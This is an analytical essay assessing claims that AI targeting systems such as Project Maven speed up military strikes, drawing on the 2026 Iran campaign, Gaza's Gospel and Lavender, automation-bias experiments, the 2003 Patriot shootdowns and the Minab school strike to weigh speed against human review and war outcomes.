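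The comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq is more specific. According to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET report by Probasco (2024), the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell and matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. CSIS quotes this passage and presents it as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. Whitworth repeated the comparison in his speech, and a Palantir architect has also made it, according to *Integrated AI*. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended a development exercise in June 2023. CSET does not sell the system, which makes the report more independent than most. But the report gives no test data for the comparison and does not define "performance", so later repetitions add little to the evidence.

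The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour seems to have started as a goal. In 2024 Probasco wrote that army leaders "hope" to have units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to choose and dismiss. Whitworth called it "a new vision" in May 2025. By March 2026 Tom's Hardware was reporting, second-hand, that he had told a Palantir conference Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Whitworth had retired the previous November, according to Hvylya, so the later version may be garbled. A recommendation is also much easier to produce than a decision. If a 20-person cell made 1,000 decisions an hour, with one person on each and nobody doing anything else, each decision would get 72 seconds.

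Smaller claims are easier to believe. Whitworth said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* that computer vision helped analysts go through 40% more imagery in a year. A senior targeting officer cited in Wikipedia's *Project Maven* estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, a gain of about 2.7 times. He was describing his own work, and his estimate covers deciding on targets, not finding them. His average time per target would fall from two minutes to 45 seconds, but it is unclear from the estimate whether he was spending less time collecting information or less time thinking about it.

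Only a few claims concern how long it takes to process a single target. Whitworth said that in an exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. According to Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*, Stanley told Palantir's conference that the process "literally took hours" and that the Pentagon had reduced this "significantly", but he gave no figure.

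The public record contains no independent measurement of how much faster Maven makes targeting. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2022 that the Maven team had managed its contracts well. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the wider effort to connect its sensors and commanders, and was not yet tracking progress towards concrete goals. Maven hired a company, MORSE, to test its software continuously, but Probasco does not give the results.

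### What an exercise can show

The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, filtering out those they may not lawfully strike, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They begin with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles tied to the exercises, so failures showed up quickly.

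Exercises like these are a good way to test whether a process works from end to end. Observers can time each step and count the people involved. They can also count errors more accurately than in a war, because the organisers know where every practice target is. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off because accuracy had dropped. This is evidence that trained users do not always accept the software's output, at least when they have time and engineers nearby.

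Real campaigns usually lack the conditions of an exercise like Scarlet Dragon, where company engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. Practice targets do not shelter among families or adapt after the first strike. An exercise can include decoys and jamming, but its designers have to anticipate the tricks an enemy would use.

The comparison with Iraq is also weak because it is unclear who should be counted besides the 20 people in the cell. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and people elsewhere train its models and maintain its data. If the cell depended on a hypothetical 300 such people, the fair comparison would be 320 against 2,000, which is about a sixfold reduction in staff instead of a hundredfold one. The Iraq cell may have had outside help too. It also used the satellites and networks of 2003, so some of the difference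 comes from two decades of better equipment rather than from Maven.

### The approval bottleneck

Even if the tenfold gain is real, it applies to part of the process. Suppose that finding a target takes 8 hours, approving it 1 hour and delivering the weapon 1 hour. If finding becomes *s* times faster, the total in hours is

8/*s* + 1 + 1.

| | Finding | Approval | Delivery | Total | Approval's share |
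|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10% |
| Finding 10 times faster | 48 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 36% |
| Finding 50 times faster | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2.2 hours | 46% |

Finding targets ten times faster makes the whole process about 3.6 times faster. Making that step another five times faster saves only 38 more minutes, and even if finding were instant, the other steps would still take two hours. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law.

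The reviewers in this example work as fast as before, but they now look slow because approval takes up a larger share of the process. Halving the approval time would have shortened the original process by 5%, compared with 18% after the tenfold gain. Delivery takes as long as approval, but a commander can order a lawyer to hurry and cannot shorten the distance a jet has to fly. If the launcher under the trees moves after two and a half hours, the strike arrives 18 minutes too late, and the hour of legal review becomes the obvious place to save that time, although nobody would have blamed the review when the process took ten hours.

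The volume of targets adds to the pressure on the people who approve them. If three teams of analysts work around the clock and each finds a target every eight hours, they produce nine a day. One approval team, also working around the clock in shifts, can review those in nine hours at an hour each. If finding targets becomes ten times faster, 90 arrive each day and need 90 hours of review. The headquarters can add three more approval teams, let most of the targets wait, or cut each review to 16 minutes. It might also give software more of the reviewers' work, or approve whole categories of target in advance. A RUSI paper asks whether people deliberate any faster as the targeting cycle shrinks, and warns that the mismatch could leave technology driving human decisions. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which generate targets for human approval, have raised the same concern.

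The intervention window opens only once the search is over, so finding targets faster does not by itself shorten it. Approval and delivery still take two hours, which leaves time for a lawyer who needs 20 minutes. Reviewers lose time only if commanders shorten approval because it has become the bottleneck, or if proposals arrive faster than reviewers can read them. A headquarters determines whether either happens when it decides how many reviewers to employ and how long they may take.

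### Ukraine and Russia

RUSI includes both Ukraine and Russia among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting. According to Tom's Hardware, US forces used Maven in 2022 to supply Ukraine with target coordinates. American analysts could then find a target for a strike that Ukrainians approved and carried out, which splits the process between two governments. Raska's example of AI sorting Ukrainian drone footage also concerns the finding stage, and does not show how long the other stages took.

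Russian forces were striking about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems, according to a CSIS analysis cited by Tom's Hardware, and the data they collected fed the AI platforms Platform-GNS and Avtomat. This is close to the American average in Iran, but the two figures are a poor basis for comparing software, because small drones can reach high totals when there are many of them. A drone pilot who spots a truck and flies into it has found the target, approved it and delivered the weapon within minutes, with no staff process for a program like Maven to shorten. AI probably saves more time in a large headquarters, where information has to pass through many people.

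### How far the first premise holds

AI probably shortens the part of targeting that runs from collecting data to proposing a strike, because software can search images that nobody would otherwise have time to open. Officials, users and outside researchers agree that AI speeds up this work, but the size of the gain is much less certain. Estimates range from 40% more imagery in a year to fifty times as many targets a day, and they measure different things. They also do not show that commanders complete the full decision cycle faster, which would include learning from the last strike and deciding what is worth attacking next.

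A better test would put three matched teams through the same scenario. One would use the old separate systems, another would use Maven's shared screen with the AI switched off, and the third would use the shared screen with the AI on. Comparing the first two teams would measure the value of putting the data in one place, and comparing the last two would measure what AI adds. Observers would time every step and count both wrong and missed targets. Scarlet Dragon already provides the soldiers, software and practice targets for such a test.

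## Whether faster striking decides wars

Nine months after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, ships were still coming under attack in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Persian Gulf oil, and Washington had no settlement. Official statements about such campaigns tend to merge target hits, military effects and political results. A target hit is a bomb landing on something, such as a missile launcher. A military effect is a change in what the enemy can do, such as firing fewer missiles. The political result is whatever leaders went to war to get, such as an Iran that never builds a nuclear weapon. An air force that bombs 50 decoys has hit 50 targets with no military effect, and a government that loses its whole navy can still refuse a settlement.

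### How fast recent campaigns were

*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (Airwars, 2026) compared the opening of the Iran war with earlier campaigns, using the totals that armed forces announced. Airwars is a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | United States and Israel | About 4,000 in the first four days | 1,000 |
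| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | 1,600 on the first day, 12,500 in about two months | Roughly 200 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel | 900 in 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen, 2025 | United States | Over 1,000 in 52 days | Just under 20 |
| Islamic State, 2014–15 | US-led coalition | Just over 3,000 in six months | About 17 |
| Iraq, 1991 | US-led coalition | 150 at the start | No daily figure |

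Airwars warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different counts, with no standard ratio between them. A target may take several strikes, each of which may use several bombs. In the first days of its air campaign over Iran, Israel announced about 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs. Airwars estimated the number of targets at around 2,000 by assuming that Israel kept up the rate of 500 it had announced for the first day.

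The table is therefore better evidence of large differences, such as the one between Iran and Yemen, than of small ones. It also compares four days in Iran with much longer periods elsewhere. The American average over the whole campaign was about 340 a day, which was lower than Israel's in the first weeks in Gaza.

### How much of the pace AI explains

Airwars thinks AI probably helped to fill the American target lists, given how many targets the military announced. But the United States and Israel both already had AI when they were hitting far fewer targets. Israel used its Gospel software in Gaza from 2023, but averaged 75 targets a day in Iran in June 2025, compared with 500 on the first day of the 2026 war. US Central Command had Maven by 2024, and Claude was added to the system late that year, according to the Arms Control Association. In spring 2025, the United States hit fewer than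 20 targets a day in Yemen. The software may have improved since then, but the United States also sent a much larger force against Iran, which had far more to bomb than the Houthis did.

The American pace also fell after the first day. The running total was about 6,000 targets in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), over 11,000 in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and over 13,000 by 6 April in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Together with the announcements from the first week, these rounded totals give approximate daily rates:

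| Days of the campaign | Targets hit | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| 5–13 | 4,000 | 440 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

If software had determined the pace of strikes, the rate should have held steady or risen as the system received new data. The high count on the first day fits Caine's account of long planning, and aircraft and missiles were already in position.

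The number of flights aircraft can make also limits how fast a force can strike. Central Command counted over 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, about 380 a day and roughly one for each target. Some of those flights dropped no bombs, and missiles hit some of the targets, but at that ratio a force would need about 5,000 flights to hit 5,000 targets in a day. Bloomberg Government reported that Admiral Cooper called the opening assault nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq. That increase is far smaller than the fiftyfold growth claimed for finding targets.

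AI probably mattered most for targets that appeared during the fighting. General Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time, according to LatestLY. If AI found all of these, nobody would have found them without it, and it played no part in preparing the other 9,000, then American forces would have hit about 240 targets a day without AI instead of 340. AI's true contribution could be larger if it also helped to compile the earlier lists, or smaller, since air forces were hunting mobile launchers long before Maven existed. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

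Air superiority also helped. Caine said that strikes on 1,500 sites had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences (Shafaq News, *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran*, 2026). Without those defences, aircraft can fly closer to their targets, stay longer and use cheaper short-range bombs.

### When good targets run out

Before October 2023, Israel's air force could hit 100 to 200 targets a day but would then run out of targets of military value, according to the Israeli magazine +972, which Airwars cites. The Gospel, an AI system that generates targets, allowed it to keep finding more.

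Simple arithmetic shows why this matters more in a long campaign than on its first day. If a force starts with a list of *L* targets, strikes *s* a day and finds *f* new ones a day, its list lasts

L / (s − f) days,

as long as it strikes faster than it finds. With an invented list of 3,000 targets, 500 strikes a day and 100 new finds, the list lasts seven and a half days, after which the pace drops to 100. If AI raises the new finds to 400 a day, the list lasts 30 days and the pace then drops only to 400. In both cases the first day looks the same.

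Israel's 2024 air campaign in Lebanon roughly fits this pattern. Israel said it hit 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and 280 on one day later that week. The number may have fallen because Israel had worked through its list of prepared targets, but it could also have sent fewer aircraft or held back for political reasons.

A force that runs short of good targets can also keep its daily count high by lowering its standards. If the first thousand targets include most of the enemy's radars and the last thousand are guard posts and empty barracks, the later strikes achieve less. Hitting a steady 300 targets a day is therefore weak evidence of a steady military effect.

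### The Iran war after nine months

President Trump announced broad aims on the first day. He promised to raze Iran's missile industry, "annihilate their navy" and stop Iran's allied armed groups from destabilising the region (Congressional Research Service, 2026). He also wanted to prevent Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs*, 2026), and he called on Iranians to overthrow their government. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), Caine described a narrower military task, which was to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. He said the force had achieved this in 38 days.

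The campaign did well by Caine's standard. Central Command counted more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed, and the White House said in late March that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90%, according to Dawn's *‘Operation Epic Fury has been a resounding military triumph’, claims White House* (2026). The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) went further and credited the campaign with helping to accomplish all the goals Trump had set. Two days after the April ceasefire, FDD's Long War Journal (2026), published by a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, compared the results with the stated goals and found several potential gaps.

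Trump had forecast a war of four to five weeks (Al-Sharif, *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*, 2026). The main bombing campaign lasted only a few days longer, but the war continued. Talks failed in April, and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a preliminary deal under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell oil freely again, which the Associated Press called a major American concession (*US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The deal also provided for reopening the Strait of Hormuz but left the fate of the nuclear programme to later talks (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026). Washington was thus bargaining partly to reopen a strait that had been open before the war. The ceasefire collapsed in July, after Iran attacked three merchant ships.

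On 4 December Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until Washington met all seven of Iran's conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. A British naval monitoring centre had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and oil cost over 30% more than before the war. Iran had refused to discuss sending its enriched uranium abroad, according to Reuters' *Iran says US peace contacts continue as Qatar talks end* (2026). Its government had survived the killing of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) judged that as of September the regime did not appear at risk of imminent collapse.

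Iran had not won either. Each side could still hurt the other, but neither could make the other accept its terms. The American blockade had turned away 163 vessels, and Al-Sharif cites an International Monetary Fund projection that Iran's economy will shrink by 7.6% in 2026. Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026) reported that Trump said he no longer needed an agreement.

The United States had meanwhile used weapons much faster than it could replace them. CSIS figures suggest that it fired about 65% of its 2,330 available Patriot interceptors between February and July. Reuters reported in August that the military had used nearly all of its two main types of ground-launched ballistic missile and just under half of its Tomahawk cruise missiles. Faster targeting cannot make up for such shortages and may bring them on sooner.

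### When bombing makes governments give in

Robert Pape, an American political scientist, studied air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War in *Bombing to Win* (1996). In his model, the value of continued resistance to a government is

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C).

*B* is what the government would gain by holding out, and *p(B)* is the probability of that gain. *C* is what it would lose by fighting on, and *p(C)* is the probability of that loss. The government gives in when *R* falls below zero.

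Bombers can try to push *R* below zero by punishment, which raises the expected cost, or by denial, which wrecks the enemy's military plan and so lowers *p(B)*. With invented values of 100 for *B*, 60 for *C* and 50% for both chances, *R* is 20 and the government fights on. Punishment that raises the chance of suffering the cost to 80% lowers *R* to 2, so the government still fights on. Denial that cuts the chance of success to 20% instead lowers *R* to −10. Pape concluded that denial sometimes works, while punishing civilians rarely does, because governments and their people will endure a great deal for aims they value highly. He was also sceptical of decapitation, meaning attacks on leaders and their communications.

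John Warden, a US Air Force officer who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, objected that precision weapons had made much of the older record irrelevant and that strikes on a country's leadership could paralyse it. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo for 78 days before Slobodan Milošević gave in. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman then made a different criticism, that it is a mistake to ask whether air power can win alone because it works together with other pressures, such as the threat of invasion. A statistical study of air campaigns up to 1999 by Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter supported part of Pape's case. It found that coercion succeeded more often when the target's forces were vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

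The attack on Iran tested Warden's theory under favourable conditions. The attackers had precise weapons and good intelligence, and they killed the supreme leader, Khamenei, and other senior officials within hours. In late March, after Khamenei's son had succeeded him, the *New York Times* described Iran's leadership as paralysed. This was the kind of confusion Boyd described, but it did not produce a surrender. It may have made one harder to arrange, since somebody must have the authority to concede.

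Pape's theory explains the stalemate better. Bombing reduced Iran's ability to fire missiles, but Iran's leverage came mostly from threatening ships, which it could do with mines and drones even after losing most of its navy. The call for an uprising probably also raised the stakes. If giving in would mean the end of the regime, *B* in the example might be 200 instead of 100. *R* would then be 10 even after denial cut the chance of success to 20%, and the government would keep fighting.

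### Outlasting a faster opponent

A weaker side can also refuse to fight the short war that its opponent wants. In *On Protracted War* (1938), written when Japan was trying to defeat China quickly, Mao Zedong argued that China should give up ground, avoid decisive battles and wear Japan down until the balance of forces changed. Andrew Mack argued in 1975, after the American withdrawal from Vietnam, that a great power fighting a small one usually has less at stake, so its public tires of the war first, and the small power only has to avoid defeat until then.

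Ivan Arreguín-Toft's 2001 study covered about two centuries of wars between unequal opponents. The stronger side won roughly three-quarters of the wars in which both sides fought in similar ways. When one side fought directly and the other indirectly, as guerrillas do against a regular army, the weaker side won nearly two-thirds. His data end before AI-enabled targeting, which could help a strong army find guerrillas who could previously hide, but would not shorten the time in which voters at home could lose patience with the war.

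Iran's campaign against shipping follows this logic, although it is not a guerrilla war. A mine can remain a threat for weeks, and insurers and shipowners react to the risk of the next one. The United States then adopted a slow strategy too, a blockade. Al-Sharif argues that patient pressure works only if time favours the side applying it, and he thinks it no longer favours Washington, which has spent $48.3 billion on the war, not counting repairs to its bases. Trump thinks the blockade is succeeding. They disagree about which side can hold out longer, and a faster kill chain does little to settle that.

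The same limit appeared in Gaza, where the attacker had a greater advantage. Israel hit 11,000 targets in 23 days in a small territory on its own border, but the war lasted two years, until the ceasefire of October 2025. Lebanon better supports the case for speed, because Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire after about two months. But by then Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon and killed Hezbollah's leader, and the two sides were at war again in March 2026.

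In Ukraine both sides strike quickly, so neither gets far ahead. Vision of Humanity (2026), a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports 35,551 Russian battlefield casualties in March 2026, 96% of them caused by drones. President Zelensky's goal is 50,000 a month, which the Ukrainian military believes would offset Russia's advantage in manpower. Some of this data comes from Ukrainian officials and may be too high, but even the reported figure is about 30% below the goal, more than four years into the war. In such a war the casualty rate matters less than whether the enemy can and will keep replacing its losses.

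### Preventing losses and deterring attacks

Advocates of speed can reply that ending the war is too demanding a test. Destroying a launcher before it fires saves the people its missile would have killed, even if the war then lasts for years. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) presents data showing that Iranian missile and drone launches fell sharply in the first four days. According to Ya Libnan, an Army report described Iran's opening barrage as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, so the fall in launches may have saved many lives.

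Speed's contribution to that fall is harder to determine. Strikes destroyed launchers and storage sites, but Iran may also have saved missiles for a longer war, and many of the earliest strikes probably came from prepared lists. Fast targeting also cannot stop a weapon that nobody detects, such as the drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March.

Speed might also prevent wars by convincing opponents that they would lose their forces before they could use them. According to Pigman, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that a kill chain measured in seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Deterrence is hard to observe because no war occurs when it works, and some governments may have decided against a fight after watching the bombing of Iran. But Iran, which had the most reason to be deterred, resumed attacking ships in July, three months after American forces hit their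 13,000th target.

These campaigns partly support the claim that the faster side gains control over its opponent, if "control" means limiting what the opponent can do with forces that sensors can find. That control lasts only while the attacker has munitions and worthwhile targets. The campaigns offer little support for the larger claim that speed brings control over the war's outcome. The United States had air superiority, years of preparation and a much faster tempo, but after nine months it still could not reopen the strait on its own terms. Iran's survival does not prove that speed was useless, because Iran might have done better against a slower attacker.

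## Human approval of targets under time pressure

According to the transfer claim, speed also takes control from people on the attacker's own side. Those closest to a strike are the analysts, lawyers and commanders who check and approve targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the kill chain. International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it doesn't specify how long verification should take.

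### What an approval has to contain

Suppose an officer must approve a strike on a warehouse that software has labelled an arms depot. To check the label, she needs other information, such as a recent photograph, and time to study it. She must also be able to judge what she sees, which includes knowing when the software tends to mistake other buildings for depots. Finally, she must be free to refuse. If she gets an angry phone call every time she refuses and never when she approves, her approval is weak evidence that the warehouse is a depot.

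Having more of one of these does not make up for lacking another. For example, extra time may not help someone judge a target if they are working from a ten-year-old photograph.

If software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors let 10 bad targets through, while reviewers who catch 20% let 80 through. In both cases a human has approved every strike. A headquarters could test its reviewers by adding known false targets to the queue and counting how many they catch, as airports do by adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans. This would be a better check than counting refusals, because a low number of refusals could mean either good software or inattentive reviewers.

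### The time budget

The average working time available for each target is

t = N × T / n,

where *N* is the number of reviewers on duty, *T* is the length of the period and *n* is the number of targets that arrive in it. Twenty reviewers facing 1,000 recommendations an hour have 1.2 person-minutes for each. If they face 1,000 targets a day and all 20 desks are staffed around the clock, they have 20 × 1,440 / 1,000 = 28.8. That takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts.

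| Workload | Person-minutes per target with 20 reviewers always on duty |
|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, the rate army leaders hoped for | 1.2 |
| 1,000 a day, as on the first day in Iran | 28.8 |
| 340 a day, the American average over 38 days | About 85 |

The rate of 1,000 targets an hour was a hoped-for capacity, and nobody has shown that American reviewers reached it in Iran. It therefore doesn't establish that each target there got about a minute of review. The other two rows don't show how long reviews in Iran took either. The number of reviewers appears to be unpublished, and staff had probably examined many of the first day's targets months earlier.

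According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the average time between strikes. It would equal the review time only if one person reviewed every target, one after another, on the day of the attack.

Averages can also understate the problem. Caine's 4,000 "dynamic" targets come to about 105 a day, which would give 20 reviewers more than four and a half person-hours per target. But a missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, and 20 people cannot check one photograph 20 times as fast as one person can. A well-staffed headquarters can therefore still run out of time on the targets that matter most.

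### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known reports of very short target reviews concern Israel's war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham published them in *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) and *"Lavender"* (2024), both for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He relied mostly on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

Gospel recommended buildings to attack. One of Abraham's sources compared the work to a factory. The source said staff followed a checklist and had no time to examine targets in depth. The Israeli military said in 2023 that a person reviews Gospel's recommendations, and that the aim was a complete match between those recommendations and the person's identification. A complete match could result from error-free software or from reviewers who approve every recommendation.

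Six officers told Abraham that the army used Lavender to identify people as targets. The system learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers chose the score above which someone became a target, and at one point the system had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate and then allowed staff to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

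The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In both accounts, software organised information about individuals and people handled the results, but the accounts differ on how much those people checked. Records of the reviews could show who is right, but Israel does not appear to have published any.

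If the officers' account is accurate, confirming that a target was male could not have caught most of the errors, because it would not clear a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked.

Reviewers probably did not have to limit themselves to 20 seconds per person because of the war. Reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Working eight-hour days, 100 reviewers could finish the longer reviews in roughly 15 days. An army that had called up several hundred thousand reservists could probably have found those reviewers, though training them would have taken longer. Abraham's sources also described superiors shouting for more targets. If enough reviewers were available, the short reviews these sources reported resulted from a choice about staffing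 and standards by people who wanted more strikes.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. People show it when they follow bad advice from the machine or miss a problem because it raised no alarm.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report one of the largest experiments in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how well tested the adviser supposedly was, and measured what participants knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. Automation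 bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. The results also varied with the difficulty of the task and participants' self-confidence.

This finding matters for Maven because the system has spread quickly, and many of its new users probably have only a little knowledge. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake. Trained officers might do better, or worse when tired and under fire.

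Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers.

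The task left participants unsure of what they had seen, so they had good reason to want advice, but the advice they got was worthless, which gave them much less reason to follow it. An analyst who can reopen the image can resolve some of that uncertainty if there is time.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that was supposed to alert them to events on their instruments. When the computer failed to give an alert, students who had it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. When the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The software was primitive by current standards, but the students had reliable instruments in front of them and stopped reading them. Better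 software may make this worse, because people have less reason to check software that is nearly always right.

Training is the usual remedy for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half saw sound advice from a chatbot, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Consulting the chatbot was voluntary. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. The sample was small and doctors are not targeting officers, but 20 hours of instruction did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice.

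None of these experiments measured how automation bias grows in a real targeting cell as reviewers get less time. To measure this, researchers would need to give trained reviewers the same mix of true and false targets at several speeds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

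The Tornado had failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Patriot software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) found that the classification criteria were too broad. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats more than to spot false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They were formally free to hold fire, but they thought doing so might get them killed.

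In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to authorise the shot, while the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode. That battery had received a false report of a ballistic missile, and when its commander ordered the launchers made ready, the system fired. Friendly airmen died in both incidents, the first with a person in the loop and the second with a person on the loop.

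The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real threats. A crew trained to treat every alarm as a missile would then be wrong almost a third of the time.

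The board recommended giving operators more control. This probably helps when they have better information than the software, but operators also misread their screens. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Relying more on the system might have prevented this shootdown, although relying on it less might have prevented the loss of the Tornado.

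### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article is based largely on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

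The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that walls and new entrances had separated it from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

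The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, which suggest that images from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown these features without officials recognising a school.

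The site entered Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. The officials said that Maven took several minutes to do work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the investigators could not explain why. Their expectation resembles that of Skitka's students, who stopped reading their instruments because they expected an alarm.

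In a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. So the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on a safeguard it did not have.

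Specialists in preventing civilian harm never reviewed the site, because the Pentagon had cut most of their posts and left them out of the planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory. The officials did not know whether a review would have saved the school.

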